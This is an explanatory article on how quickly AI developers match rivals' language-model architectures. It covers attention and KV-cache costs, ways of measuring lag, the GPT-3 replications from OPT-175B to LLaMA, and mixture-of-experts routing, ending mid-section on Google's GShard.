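# How quickly AI developers match a rival's architecture once it has worked at scale

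## What counts as matching a design, and how the delay is measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its architecture is the arrangement of the computations inside it. When a new architecture works in one developer's very large model, other developers copy the design, adapt it or reach the same performance another way. The time this takes affects how much a company can gain from a good design and how long it could stay ahead by keeping the design secret. The measured delay depends on which events mark its start and end and on what counts as a match, so the same history can yield a delay of two months or three years.

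### The transformer and its two running costs

Most of today's language models descend from the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 8,192 numbers (Serret, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, 2026). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 80 in Llama 3 70B. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. The network then outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

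The layers multiply these vectors by numbers called parameters, or weights, and the "70B" in the model's name means it has about 70 billion of them. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them on a large amount of text until the model's predictions are good. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that this takes. The larger translation model of Vaswani and colleagues took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, or three and a half days on eight graphics processors. In 2022 Ben Cottier studied how models like OpenAI's GPT-3 had spread. His report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, counts a model as similar to GPT-3 only if its training took at least 10²³ FLOP, more than 4,000 times as much as the translation model.

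Attention is the step that many of the later designs alter. From each token's vector the layer computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with three learned matrices. To update a token, the model takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including itself. The dot product is a single number, large when the two vectors point the same way. The model divides each of these numbers by the square root of the key's length, d_k, and a function called softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at once, with queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

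Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

In "the pump failed because its seal had cracked", a trained model might put a large weight on "pump" when it updates the vector for "its", which adds information about the pump to that vector. Each layer runs many of these computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. Raschka notes in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* that different heads can specialise, for example one in neighbouring words and another in grammar.

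Because each query is compared with every earlier key, a text of n tokens needs an n × n table of weights, nearly half of it empty because tokens can't look ahead. A thousand tokens make a table of a million entries, and a hundred thousand tokens make one of ten billion. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that an attention layer needs on the order of n² × d operations, where d is the length of a token's vector, compared with n × d² for the recurrent networks that were then standard. This was acceptable because sentences in translation work were usually shorter than d, and because a transformer trains on all positions at once, while a recurrent network has to finish one position before it starts the next. With a text of 128,000 tokens and vectors of 8,192 numbers, n is now about sixteen times d, so the attention layer needs more operations than the recurrent one.

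Generating text also takes memory. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the software computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the cache's size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number, where the first 2 stands for a key and a value. For Llama 3 70B, that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2, or 327,680 bytes. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore takes up 42 GB, on top of 140 GB for the weights. A text of a million tokens takes up 328 GB, more than four Nvidia H100 processors can hold. The model also has to reread the cache for every token it writes.

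These figures already include the saving from grouped-query attention. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads but only eight sets of keys and values, each shared by eight heads. Without this sharing, the cache for the same 128,000 tokens would be about 336 GB. Other designs store a compressed vector in place of full keys and values, read only a selected part of the earlier text, or condense that text into a state of fixed size.

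### Architecture is one ingredient of four

Architecture here means the kind of attention, the form of the feed-forward step and the way the parts connect. It excludes the training method, the data and the scale (the number of parameters and the training compute). Because performance depends on all of these, a developer can match the performance of a rival's model with a different architecture, or copy the architecture and still build a much weaker model.

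GPT-3 provides an example of each. Cottier estimated that later rules for balancing model size against the amount of training text cut the compute needed for an equivalent model by a factor of about three, without changing the architecture. Conversely, the research collective EleutherAI took its settings from OpenAI's published paper but had not yet managed to replicate GPT-3 when Cottier wrote.

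The delay therefore needs two measures. Adoption lag is the time between one developer demonstrating a design at scale and another releasing a large model that uses it. A demonstration is at scale if the model's training compute is near that of the largest runs of its time. Smaller demonstrations don't count because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Capability lag is the time between one developer's model reaching a level of performance and another developer's model matching it, using any design. Measuring this requires a common metric, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

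The lag in adopting a design can differ greatly from the lag in capability. A small company may adopt a new kind of attention within weeks but remain a year behind in capability because it lacks compute, while a large one may catch up in performance without ever using the design. Capability lag can also miss the benefits of an architecture. A design that shrinks the KV cache mainly makes a model cheaper to run, so a developer that halves its costs this way may have a real advantage that doesn't show up in benchmark scores.

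### One history, twelve answers

Suppose a laboratory invents a new form of attention in March 2023 and tries it in small models. It finishes training a large model with the design in January 2024, publishes a paper in June 2024 and releases the weights in September 2024. A rival completes a model with the same design in November 2024 but does not release it. Another company releases an open-weight model with the design, one whose weights anyone can download, in April 2025. By March 2026 most large developers use the design. These hypothetical dates give the following lags in months.

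| Clock starts at | First private match (Nov 2024) | First open-weight match (Apr 2025) | Use by most large developers (Mar 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention (Mar 2023) | 20 | 25 | 36 |
| End of training (Jan 2024) | 10 | 15 | 26 |
| Publication (Jun 2024) | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| Release of weights (Sep 2024) | 2 | 7 | 18 |

All twelve figures are correct, but they measure different things. The delay from publication shows how fast rivals can copy a design once they know of it. In this example, it is ten months from the paper to the first rival release. To measure how long the laboratory was ahead, the count should start at the end of training, because the five months in which it had the model and told nobody were part of its lead. Starting at invention mostly measures how long the inventor took to trust its own idea. The last column shows whether the industry has settled on the design, but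 it is of little use for measuring a lead, which may end as soon as one strong rival has the design.

Training dates are harder to find than release dates, because developers usually announce a release but seldom the day training ended. Cottier gives the lag behind GPT-3 as seven months to a better model, or 23 months to a successful replica with accessible weights. The seven-month figure runs from the publication of OpenAI's paper to the date when DeepMind privately had its Gopher model, which the Gopher paper disclosed a year later. Measured from paper to paper, the same lag is 19 months. Measuring from a public event to a private one always makes the follower look faster, and published estimates do not always make clear that they do this.

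### How a design travels

Cottier distinguished four routes of diffusion. In open publication, a developer makes a method, dataset, code or trained model public. In replication, a developer trains a new model from random starting values with an identical architecture, and its results on the same benchmarks are within 2 per cent of the original's, a threshold Cottier called somewhat arbitrary. In incremental research, a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets something comparable or better. In multiple discovery, two developers arrive at the same idea independently.

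A company that could replicate a rival's model would usually rather use its resources to build a better one. Most adoption is therefore likely to be incremental, so someone has to judge whether the new model keeps enough of the original design to count as the same. There is no numerical threshold, such as a 2 per cent rule, for that judgement. One author may call a design with a changed gate or a different ratio of layers adoption, while another may call it a new invention.

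Some forms of open publication reveal more than others. A paper describes a design, sometimes incompletely. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one released with its complete weights, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run it, so nobody has to guess how the parts are arranged. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) objects to calling these releases open source because they do not include the training pipeline or the datasets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer cannot recall weights once they are out, so a laboratory that wants to keep an architecture to itself has to keep the weights closed from the start.

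Leaks, espionage and extortion are further routes. Cottier named them but left them out because leaks and espionage did not seem to have played a part up to then. People who change employers also carry knowledge with them, mostly lawfully. "Attention Is All You Need", the transformer paper, notes that two of its eight authors did the work while at Google. A rival can get a design by any of these routes before it is published, which makes a lag measured from publication too short or even negative. An undetected theft has no known date. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, passes on some of a model's performance but reveals almost nothing about its architecture, so it can shorten the capability lag without changing the adoption lag.

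### Where the measurements go wrong

The delay is hard to measure at closed laboratories because they do not disclose their designs. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* describes a closed model as one that takes in text and returns text through a hidden procedure, which may involve several language models and other processing. Outsiders can date only the disclosure of a design, so Raschka draws his survey of attention designs from open-weight models. Any adoption lag based on such a survey therefore covers only developers who publish.

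The measured lag is too long if a closed rival adopted the design early without saying so. If a closed laboratory was using the design before its supposed inventor published, the lag is measured from the wrong date, and the "follower" may have been first. The GPT-3 years are probably the best-documented period, since every developer in Cottier's case studies published details of its architecture and training process. He gave a 70 per cent chance that the three leading developers would become more closed afterwards.

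An average lag leaves out designs that nobody has copied yet. In another invented example, rivals copied three designs after four, six and eight months, and nobody has copied two others, which are 20 and 30 months old. The average for the copied designs is six months, but the average for all five must be at least 13.6 months, even if rivals copy the remaining two tomorrow. Statisticians call such data censored and have methods for handling it, but these require a list of the uncopied designs, which hardly anyone keeps. The bias is greatest for recent designs. One that appeared six months ago either has a lag of under six months or hasn't been copied and is left out, so a table of recent cases will seem to show copying speeding up whether or not it has.

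Developers sometimes decline designs they could use, so an uncopied design doesn't always mean its originator kept a lead. The Indian developer Sarvam used grouped-query attention in its 30-billion-parameter model and multi-head latent attention, the compressed-cache design of the Chinese company DeepSeek, in its 105-billion-parameter model. Raschka thinks the choice was deliberate, since the team had implemented both, and reports colleagues' view that the DeepSeek design is worthwhile only in large models. Someone who counted adopters using only the smaller model would have wrongly classed Sarvam as slow to match the design.

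Two similar designs need not have a common source. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists 14 architectural features that were each invented three to five times by separate research groups. Attention and gating are among those invented five times. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its tally depends on how broadly a feature is defined. Attention drops to four if the inventions must come from different fields of application and share no authors. The tally also spans fields such as vision and translation, where groups read less of one another's work than rival language-model developers do. Even so, the finding suggests that a similar design and a later date are not enough to infer copying.

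Independent invention also affects how to interpret a lag when a rival did copy. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have reached GPT-3's capabilities, or the scaling results behind them, in about six months, with a 90 per cent interval of one to 18 months. The time a rival saved through publication is the difference between that hypothetical delay and the actual one, and only the actual delay can be measured.

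## GPT-3 and the models that matched it, 2020 to 2023

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to a particular task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 could often do a task without further training, given a description and a few worked examples in its input. Researchers call this few-shot learning.

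GPT-3 was a transformer much like OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's contribution was to show how much such a model improved when it was made more than a hundred times larger. Rivals therefore had little to learn about the architecture, and the GPT-3 years mainly show how long they took to match its capabilities.

The GPT-3 paper disclosed most of the design details a competent team would need: the number of layers and attention heads, the length of the vectors, the learning rates and batch sizes, and the broad make-up of the training text. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens, 60 per cent of them from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from other web text, books and Wikipedia. It did not release the weights, the training code or the dataset. Nor did it explain the software that spread the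 training over many processors, or how it dealt with the instabilities that affect very large training runs. Outsiders could use the model only through an API, which let them send text to OpenAI's servers and receive text back.

OpenAI probably had GPT-3 for months before it published the paper. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a later part of his study, Cottier guesses that training ended in October 2019, seven months before publication. He attributes three of those months to testing and writing and the other four to deliberate delay. A senior member of OpenAI had told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company held the paper back.

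### The models that followed

The table lists GPT-3 and ten later models in the order their developers made them public. Most of the training compute figures use a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The exceptions are OPT-175B, whose figure comes from Meta's project records, and HyperCLOVA and GPT-NeoX-20B, for which estimates conflict.

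| Model | Developer | Made public | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 3.1 × 10²³ | API |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204 | 0.5 to 7 × 10²³ | Weights closed |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Aug 2021 | 178 | 3.2 × 10²³ | API |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | Oct 2021 | 530 | 8.6 × 10²³ | Weights closed |
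| Gopher | DeepMind | Dec 2021 | 280 | 5.0 × 10²³ | Weights closed |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | Feb 2022 | 20 | 0.5 to 0.9 × 10²³ | Open download |
| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | 540 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Weights closed |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 | 4.3 × 10²³ | Weights on request, for research |
| BLOOM | BigScience | Jul 2022 | 176 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Open download |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, Zhipu.AI | Aug 2022 | 130 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Weights on request |
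| LLaMA (largest version) | Meta | Feb 2023 | 65 | 5.5 × 10²³ | Weights on request, for research |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to which of these models matched GPT-3. PanGu-alpha, which Huawei and several Chinese institutions built in 2021, had 207 billion parameters, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, with roughly a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Cottier was 90 per cent confident that it was clearly weaker than GPT-3. For HyperCLOVA, a Korean-language model from the internet company Naver, he found little beyond a press release, and the published and derived estimates of its compute differed by more than a factor of ten. He gave even odds that HyperCLOVA was at least as capable as GPT-3.

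### Seven months to a better model, or fourteen

Most of what is known about the timing comes from Cottier's Rethink Priorities study. He spent about 500 hours on it and interviewed or wrote to about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3. Two of the nine, PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B, fell short of GPT-3. A wider survey up to September 2022 found 13 models that he considered GPT-3-like. These met his threshold of 10²³ FLOP, predicted text, and used all their parameters for every token.

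He was 90 per cent confident that Gopher, from the London laboratory DeepMind, was the first model to beat GPT-3. DeepMind reported that Gopher improved on the best earlier results, including GPT-3's, in 81 per cent of the tasks it compared. His figure of seven months runs to December 2020, the date on Gopher's model card (a standard description of a model). DeepMind published the Gopher paper a year later, and an appendix records 920 hours of training in November and December 2020.

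The seven months understate OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI had also been holding back a finished model. If GPT-3's training did end in October 2019, the two models were finished about 14 months apart. That is a more useful measure of OpenAI's lead, but it depends on a guessed date that OpenAI has not confirmed.

Even 14 months may not measure how long DeepMind took to respond to GPT-3, because it was already working on larger language models. Geoffrey Irving, who joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that this work began soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier thought the catch-up was unusually fast for such a large increase in compute. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs took about 12 months to produce Jurassic-1-Jumbo. By Cottier's estimate, Google took about 18 months to produce PaLM, which it published five months later.

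### Conviction at the top, compute everywhere else

Google was slow for a company with its resources. Iulia Turc, a former Google Research engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google's could have built an equivalent of GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but she did not know whether it would have been a priority. Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and processors they needed, but were not convinced that a much larger model would repay its cost until they saw GPT-3. He guessed that knowing about GPT-3 brought both companies' work forward by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of one to 18 months. He could not tell whether inside knowledge, the paper or the later publicity accounted for most of this effect. Public excitement rose sharply only after people began to post the API's output on Twitter.

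Another of his estimates supports the idea that OpenAI was simply willing to spend more, sooner. He combined two readings of the trend in training compute with one researcher's opinion, and estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than expected. The three methods gave widely different results of 25, 2 and 12 months.

Compute was the main obstacle for everyone else, followed by skilled staff. Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3, with a 90 per cent interval of $5 million to $33 million, and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, Meta's replication. Including trial runs and experiments, the totals were about $49 million and $6 million. OpenAI's core team had 25 people and Meta's had 11. Hardware explains much of the fall in cost. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 processor, which can do at most 125 trillion operations a second, and Meta used the A100, which can do 312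 trillion. The companies' reported figures also imply that Meta kept its processors busier, at 47 per cent of their peak speed against 21 per cent for OpenAI. Faster processors and higher utilisation together give a factor of about 5.6, most of the sevenfold difference in the cost of the final runs, though Cottier doubted that developers measured utilisation in the same way.

To see how far skill could replace money, he wrote the compute budget of a project, B, as

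B = Q × c × K × D / U

Here Q is the number of operations in the final run, and c is the on-demand rental price per operation at full speed. K is total compute divided by the compute used in the final run, D is the fraction of the rental price that the team pays, and U is the fraction of peak speed it achieves. For GPT-3 on rented A100s in 2022, Q × c was about $0.8 million. A team with $1 million therefore needed U / (K × D) to be about 0.82. It could reach that with U = 0.5, K = 2 and D = 0.3, which meant very efficient code, almost no failed runs and its own data centre. Cottier knew of only one group, at Google, that had reached that level of utilisation. With $10 million, the requirement fell to 0.082, and a team could rent its processors, run them at 30 per cent of peak speed and use four-fifths of its compute on experiments and mistakes. He thought four people with two years' experience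 between them could manage that.

Few groups had both such people and $10 million. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of the first two years came from a company with more than $10 million and a focus on machine learning, sometimes in partnership with a university or a state body. EleutherAI was founded to replicate GPT-3 but had no money of its own to do it. CoreWeave, a young cloud company that wanted to test its hardware, gave the group enough free processors to train a 20-billion-parameter model. Sid Black, the model's main developer, told Cottier that with more processors the group could probably have replicated GPT-3, and later put the chance at 40 to 50 per cent.

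### What publication saved

Since OpenAI published some parts of its recipe and withheld others, Cottier could estimate what each was worth. He started with hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate and batch size that a developer fixes before training. Drawing on his own intuition and one expert's view, he estimated that finding good values for a new model of this size would take about 16 per cent of a project's compute. He halved that because a team without GPT-3's values could have started from those of similar models. He therefore estimated that publication saved a replicator about 8 per cent, or $440,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 20 per cent. For EleutherAI, which could not afford its own search, he put the time saved at two weeks in one part of the study and one month in another.

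Cottier estimates that the lack of open training code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by about two months and OPT-175B by about two weeks. He also estimates that the lack of a large enough public dataset, and of code to prepare one, delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by about four weeks. Each estimate has a wide interval. Even so, secrecy about code and data accounts for only weeks or a few months of delays of about two years, which fits his view that compute was the main obstacle.

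Other companies also filled some of the gaps. In 2021 Nvidia researchers described how to combine several ways of dividing a model among thousands of processors, and the company's free Megatron-LM software implemented this. The teams behind OPT-175B, BLOOM, Jurassic-1-Jumbo and GPT-NeoX-20B all used it. Nvidia had a commercial reason to help, because the code needed Nvidia processors to run. Cottier called this pattern a diffusion cascade, in which the originator keeps its model closed but others publish tools, datasets and smaller models until the missing pieces are available elsewhere.

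He expected leading developers to respond by publishing less, to protect their products and technical advantage, avoid regulators' attention, and limit misuse. He gave a 65 per cent chance that Google would open up fewer of its best language models than before. He also gave a 70 per cent chance that, over the following five years, at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately release its own. OpenAI did publish less in March 2023, when it announced GPT-4 without giving the model's size or architecture.

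### How Meta trained OPT-175B

EleutherAI was trying to replicate GPT-3 but had so far produced only GPT-NeoX-20B, a much smaller and weaker model published in February 2022. To Cottier's knowledge, Meta was the first to publish a full-size model meant as a replication. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, whose architecture and settings largely follow OpenAI's. The largest has 96 layers, 96 attention heads and vectors of 12,288 numbers. Meta also released the code and its engineers' logbook of what went wrong.

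Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 A100 processors from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, according to *OPT-175B*, an online summary of the project's records. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, engineers stopped the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. The team replaced more than 100 machines and estimated that there were also over 70 automatic restarts. At the speed Meta reported, the computation would have taken about 33 days, so the processors did useful work for only 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

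Training was numerically unstable too. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, should fall during training, but it sometimes shot up and stayed up. Zhang and colleagues could usually recover by going back to an earlier saved copy and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. They also tightened the limit on the size of each update early in the run. They tried a simpler optimisation method but switched back when progress stalled. Part of the trouble may have come from float16, the 16-bit number format they used, which covers a narrow range of values. To stop small values from rounding to zero, the software multiplied the loss by an adjustable factor, and the team noticed that this factor tended to collapse when the loss diverged.

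These difficulties came from running a thousand processors for two months, and OpenAI had published almost nothing about how to do that. None of them concerned the design of the network, which Meta got from OpenAI's paper.

Meta let anyone download the versions of OPT with up to 66 billion parameters. *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* invited researchers to apply for access to the largest version, whose licence ruled out commercial use. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people would qualify.

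### How BigScience organised BLOOM

BLOOM was nearly the same size but came from BigScience, an open research workshop that Hugging Face started with two French public computing bodies, GENCI and IDRIS. BigScience was not a legal entity. Researchers from universities and companies took part, along with unaffiliated people, and French research agencies contributed about €3 million of computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. Stas Bekman of Hugging Face, who seems to have done the most to get the model trained, told Cottier that a few dozen people had worked on its design but probably only three on the engineering. The French state thus paid for compute that Hugging Face, a small company, could not afford, and relied on the company for the specialists it lacked.

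BigScience deliberately changed parts of GPT-3's approach for BLOOM. It trained the model on many languages, used a different method to mark the positions of tokens and let anyone download the weights.

### Whether the copies were as good

Cottier's figure of 23 months for a successful replication, from late May 2020 to early May 2022, holds only if OPT-175B was as good as GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues called the two comparable. They tested their models on 16 standard language tasks, using GPT-3's prompts, and compared the results with the scores in OpenAI's paper. They left two tasks out of the averages because those seemed to favour one family of models or the other. With no worked examples in the prompt, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. With one or more examples, they describe the averages as similar in the text, but say in the chart's caption that OPT lagged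 behind. The lag is awkward for the comparison because GPT-3 had become famous for few-shot learning.

OPT-175B was about 2 per cent less accurate than GPT-3 on average over 14 tasks, so it only just passed Cottier's 2 per cent test. He had chosen that threshold partly because Meta's researchers described their model as comparable to GPT-3, so the test was partly circular. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely to be significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. He also wrote that he would probably not class OPT-175B as a successful replication if he were starting again. Readers had told him that people who used the model found it much weaker than its scores suggested.

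In *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023), Jingfeng Yang counted a reproduction as a failure if a model of similar or greater size did not reach the performance reported in OpenAI's original paper. By that standard, he judged OPT-175B and BLOOM to be failures, to some extent. PaLM succeeded, but Google had not released it.

Yang put much of the blame on the training text. OpenAI and Google had used a trained classifier to filter out poor web pages, and Meta and BigScience had not. Meta's text still contained many duplicates, while BLOOM's leaned heavily on academic datasets and so lacked the variety of ordinary web pages. His figures for the amount of text are revealing:

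| Model | Tokens in the training corpus (billions) | Tokens seen in training (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 500 | 300 |
| OPT-175B | 180 | 300 |
| BLOOM | 341 | 366 |
| PaLM | 780 | 770 |

OPT-175B trained on as many tokens as GPT-3, and BLOOM trained on more, so the length of training cannot explain why they did worse than GPT-3. But Meta had so little text that OPT-175B went through it about 1.7 times on average, while GPT-3 trained for less than one full pass through OpenAI's corpus.

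Yang also suspected the methods the two teams had used to keep training stable. Meta repeatedly changed its settings during the run. BigScience added a normalisation step after the embedding layer to fix an instability it had seen with float16, then trained the final model in bfloat16, whose wider range may have made the step unnecessary. Other researchers had found that this step made models worse at tasks presented without examples. When PaLM's loss spiked, Google's engineers restarted training from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the next few hundred batches of data.

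These causes are plausible, but Yang inferred them by comparing papers. Testing them would have required retraining a model of this size several times, with one change each time, at a cost of millions of dollars. He also mentions a small difference in architecture, which is that OPT's feed-forward layers used ReLU, a simpler function than the GELU used in GPT-3. Cottier's definition of a replica requires an identical architecture, so OPT-175B does not meet it.

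Yang cited two sources of independent evidence: users' experience and HELM, Stanford University's project to put many language models through the same tests. OpenAI's then-current models did much better on HELM than the open ones. But OpenAI had by then further trained the models behind its API to follow instructions, so this result cannot show that OPT-175B was worse than the GPT-3 of 2020. Yang anticipated this objection, noting that instruction-trained versions of OPT and BLOOM also trailed OpenAI's models. That weakens the objection but does not remove it, because OpenAI's instruction training may have been better.

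OPT-175B was probably worse than GPT-3, though nobody measured the gap well. The 23 months are a sound figure for the time until the first serious attempt that its developer could present as a match, but only a lower limit on the time until a replica of equal quality.

The evidence that GLM-130B matched GPT-3 is somewhat stronger. A group at Tsinghua University announced the model in August 2022 and reported that it beat GPT-3 by about one percentage point on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and by four and nine points on two other benchmarks. Cottier thought GLM-130B was probably better overall, but suspected that the group had picked favourable results. In October 2022, outsiders still had to apply for access to the weights.

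### LLaMA and the 33-month lag

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Its researchers reported that the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. On MMLU that version scored 46.9 per cent and the largest one 63.4 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent for GPT-3. The developer again reported its own scores, but the largest model's lead of nearly 20 points is far larger than any reported for earlier open models.

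Meta took a different route to this result than it had with OPT. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers had shown, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier applied DeepMind's formula to GPT-3 and calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, should predict text equally well using about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the original compute. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version, trained on one trillion tokens, was close to that size and amount of data. By the usual rule, training it took about 0.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the minimum in Cottier's definition of a GPT-3-like model, so a survey using that definition would have missed it.

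LLaMA came out 33 months after GPT-3's paper and about 40 months after GPT-3's training probably ended. It is arguable whether LLaMA was downloadable at that point, since Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied. Someone leaked them about a week later, after which anyone could get a copy, though without Meta's permission. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to the general public in July 2023, 38 months after the GPT-3 paper.

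LLaMA is also one of the few models from this period that show when a developer adopted an architectural feature. In April 2022, Google described PaLM, which used SwiGLU, a feed-forward step with a learned gate. Meta's researchers used the same step in LLaMA ten months later and credited PaLM.

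## Mixture-of-experts models before and after Mixtral, 2020 to 2025

GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) has several feed-forward networks side by side in a layer and sends each token through only a few of them, so a developer can add parameters without adding much computation per token. Google published very large MoE models from June 2020, but few other developers released one until the French company Mistral AI brought out Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. GPT-3 had little new architecture for rivals to learn, whereas the MoE architecture was new, and anyone could read how it worked for more than three years before it became common.

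### How a mixture of experts works

Mistral kept the attention step of an ordinary transformer and replaced the feed-forward network in each layer with eight separate ones, called experts. Each layer also has a router, which is a small learned matrix, W_g. For a token with vector x, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, give the output of the layer as

y = Σᵢ Softmax(Top2(x · W_g))ᵢ × Eᵢ(x)

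The layer multiplies x by W_g, which gives eight scores, one for each expert. It keeps the two highest scores and sets the other six to minus infinity, so softmax gives those six experts a weight of exactly zero. If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The two chosen experts process x, and the software skips the rest. The layer then multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results. The next token may go to a different pair of experts, and so may the same token in the next layer.

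Jiang and colleagues found little division by subject among Mixtral's experts. In the three layers they examined, papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy texts went to the eight experts in nearly the same proportions. The router seemed to respond more to the form of the text. For example, it always sent the indentation in computer code to the same experts. Neighbouring tokens also often went to the same expert. In a middle layer, two successive tokens had the same first choice about 24 to 28 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent under random routing.

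If a router learns only to pick the best experts, an expert that happens to get more tokens early on improves faster, so the router tends to send it even more. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes how a few busy experts then handle most of the tokens while others barely learn. This also wastes hardware, because developers usually place the experts on different processors, and the idle processors have to wait for the busy ones.

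The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, use

penalty = α × N × Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives to that expert. With eight experts in equal use, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/8, and the part after α comes to 1. If the router sends everything to one expert with full confidence, it comes to 8. Training cannot act on fᵢ directly, since it is a count and does not change smoothly with the router's parameters, but it can lower Pᵢ, and the push is strongest for the experts with the largest fᵢ. The factor α has to be large enough to spread the tokens and small enough not to interfere with learning to predict text. Fedus and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01.

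They also capped the number of tokens each expert can process from a batch. With 8,000 tokens, eight experts and 25 per cent slack, the cap is 1,250. A token that is assigned to a full expert skips the feed-forward step and moves on to the next layer unchanged. This typically happened to fewer than 1 per cent of tokens.

### Total and active parameters in Mixtral 8x7B

Mixtral 8x7B has fewer than the 56 billion parameters its name implies, because its eight experts share everything outside the feed-forward step. The model has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each expert in a layer consists of three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336 numbers, or about 176 million parameters. The dimensions that Jiang and colleagues published give the following totals.

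| Part of the model | Parameters (billions) | Used for any one token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (8 in each of 32 layers, 2 used) | 45.10 | 11.27 |
| Attention | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Input and output vocabulary | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Routers | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Total | 46.7 | 12.9 |

A model needs roughly two operations per active parameter to process a token, so Mixtral needs about 26 billion. Llama 2 70B, Meta's dense model of July 2023, needs about 140 billion, more than five times as many. If Mixtral ran all eight experts, it would need about 93 billion. Training takes three times as many operations per token, because it also includes calculating how to adjust the weights.

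The design does not save memory in the same way, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all 46.7 billion parameters have to be loaded. At two bytes each they take up 93 GB, more than a single 80 GB processor can hold. Nathan Lambert explained in his newsletter Interconnects that this suits large companies better than hobbyists, because a company that serves many users at once processes their tokens in batches, which uses all the experts and spreads the cost of the memory. Someone running the model at home for one person pays for the same memory but leaves most of it idle at any moment.

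### Google's three demonstrations

Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google put MoE layers into recurrent networks in 2017. GShard, published in June 2020, brought them to the transformer at a much larger size. Lepikhin and colleagues built a model with 600 billion parameters to translate 100 languages into English, and trained it in four days on 2,048 of Google's TPU v3 cores. Their best dense model, with 2.3 billion parameters, took six weeks on the same number of cores and translated less well.

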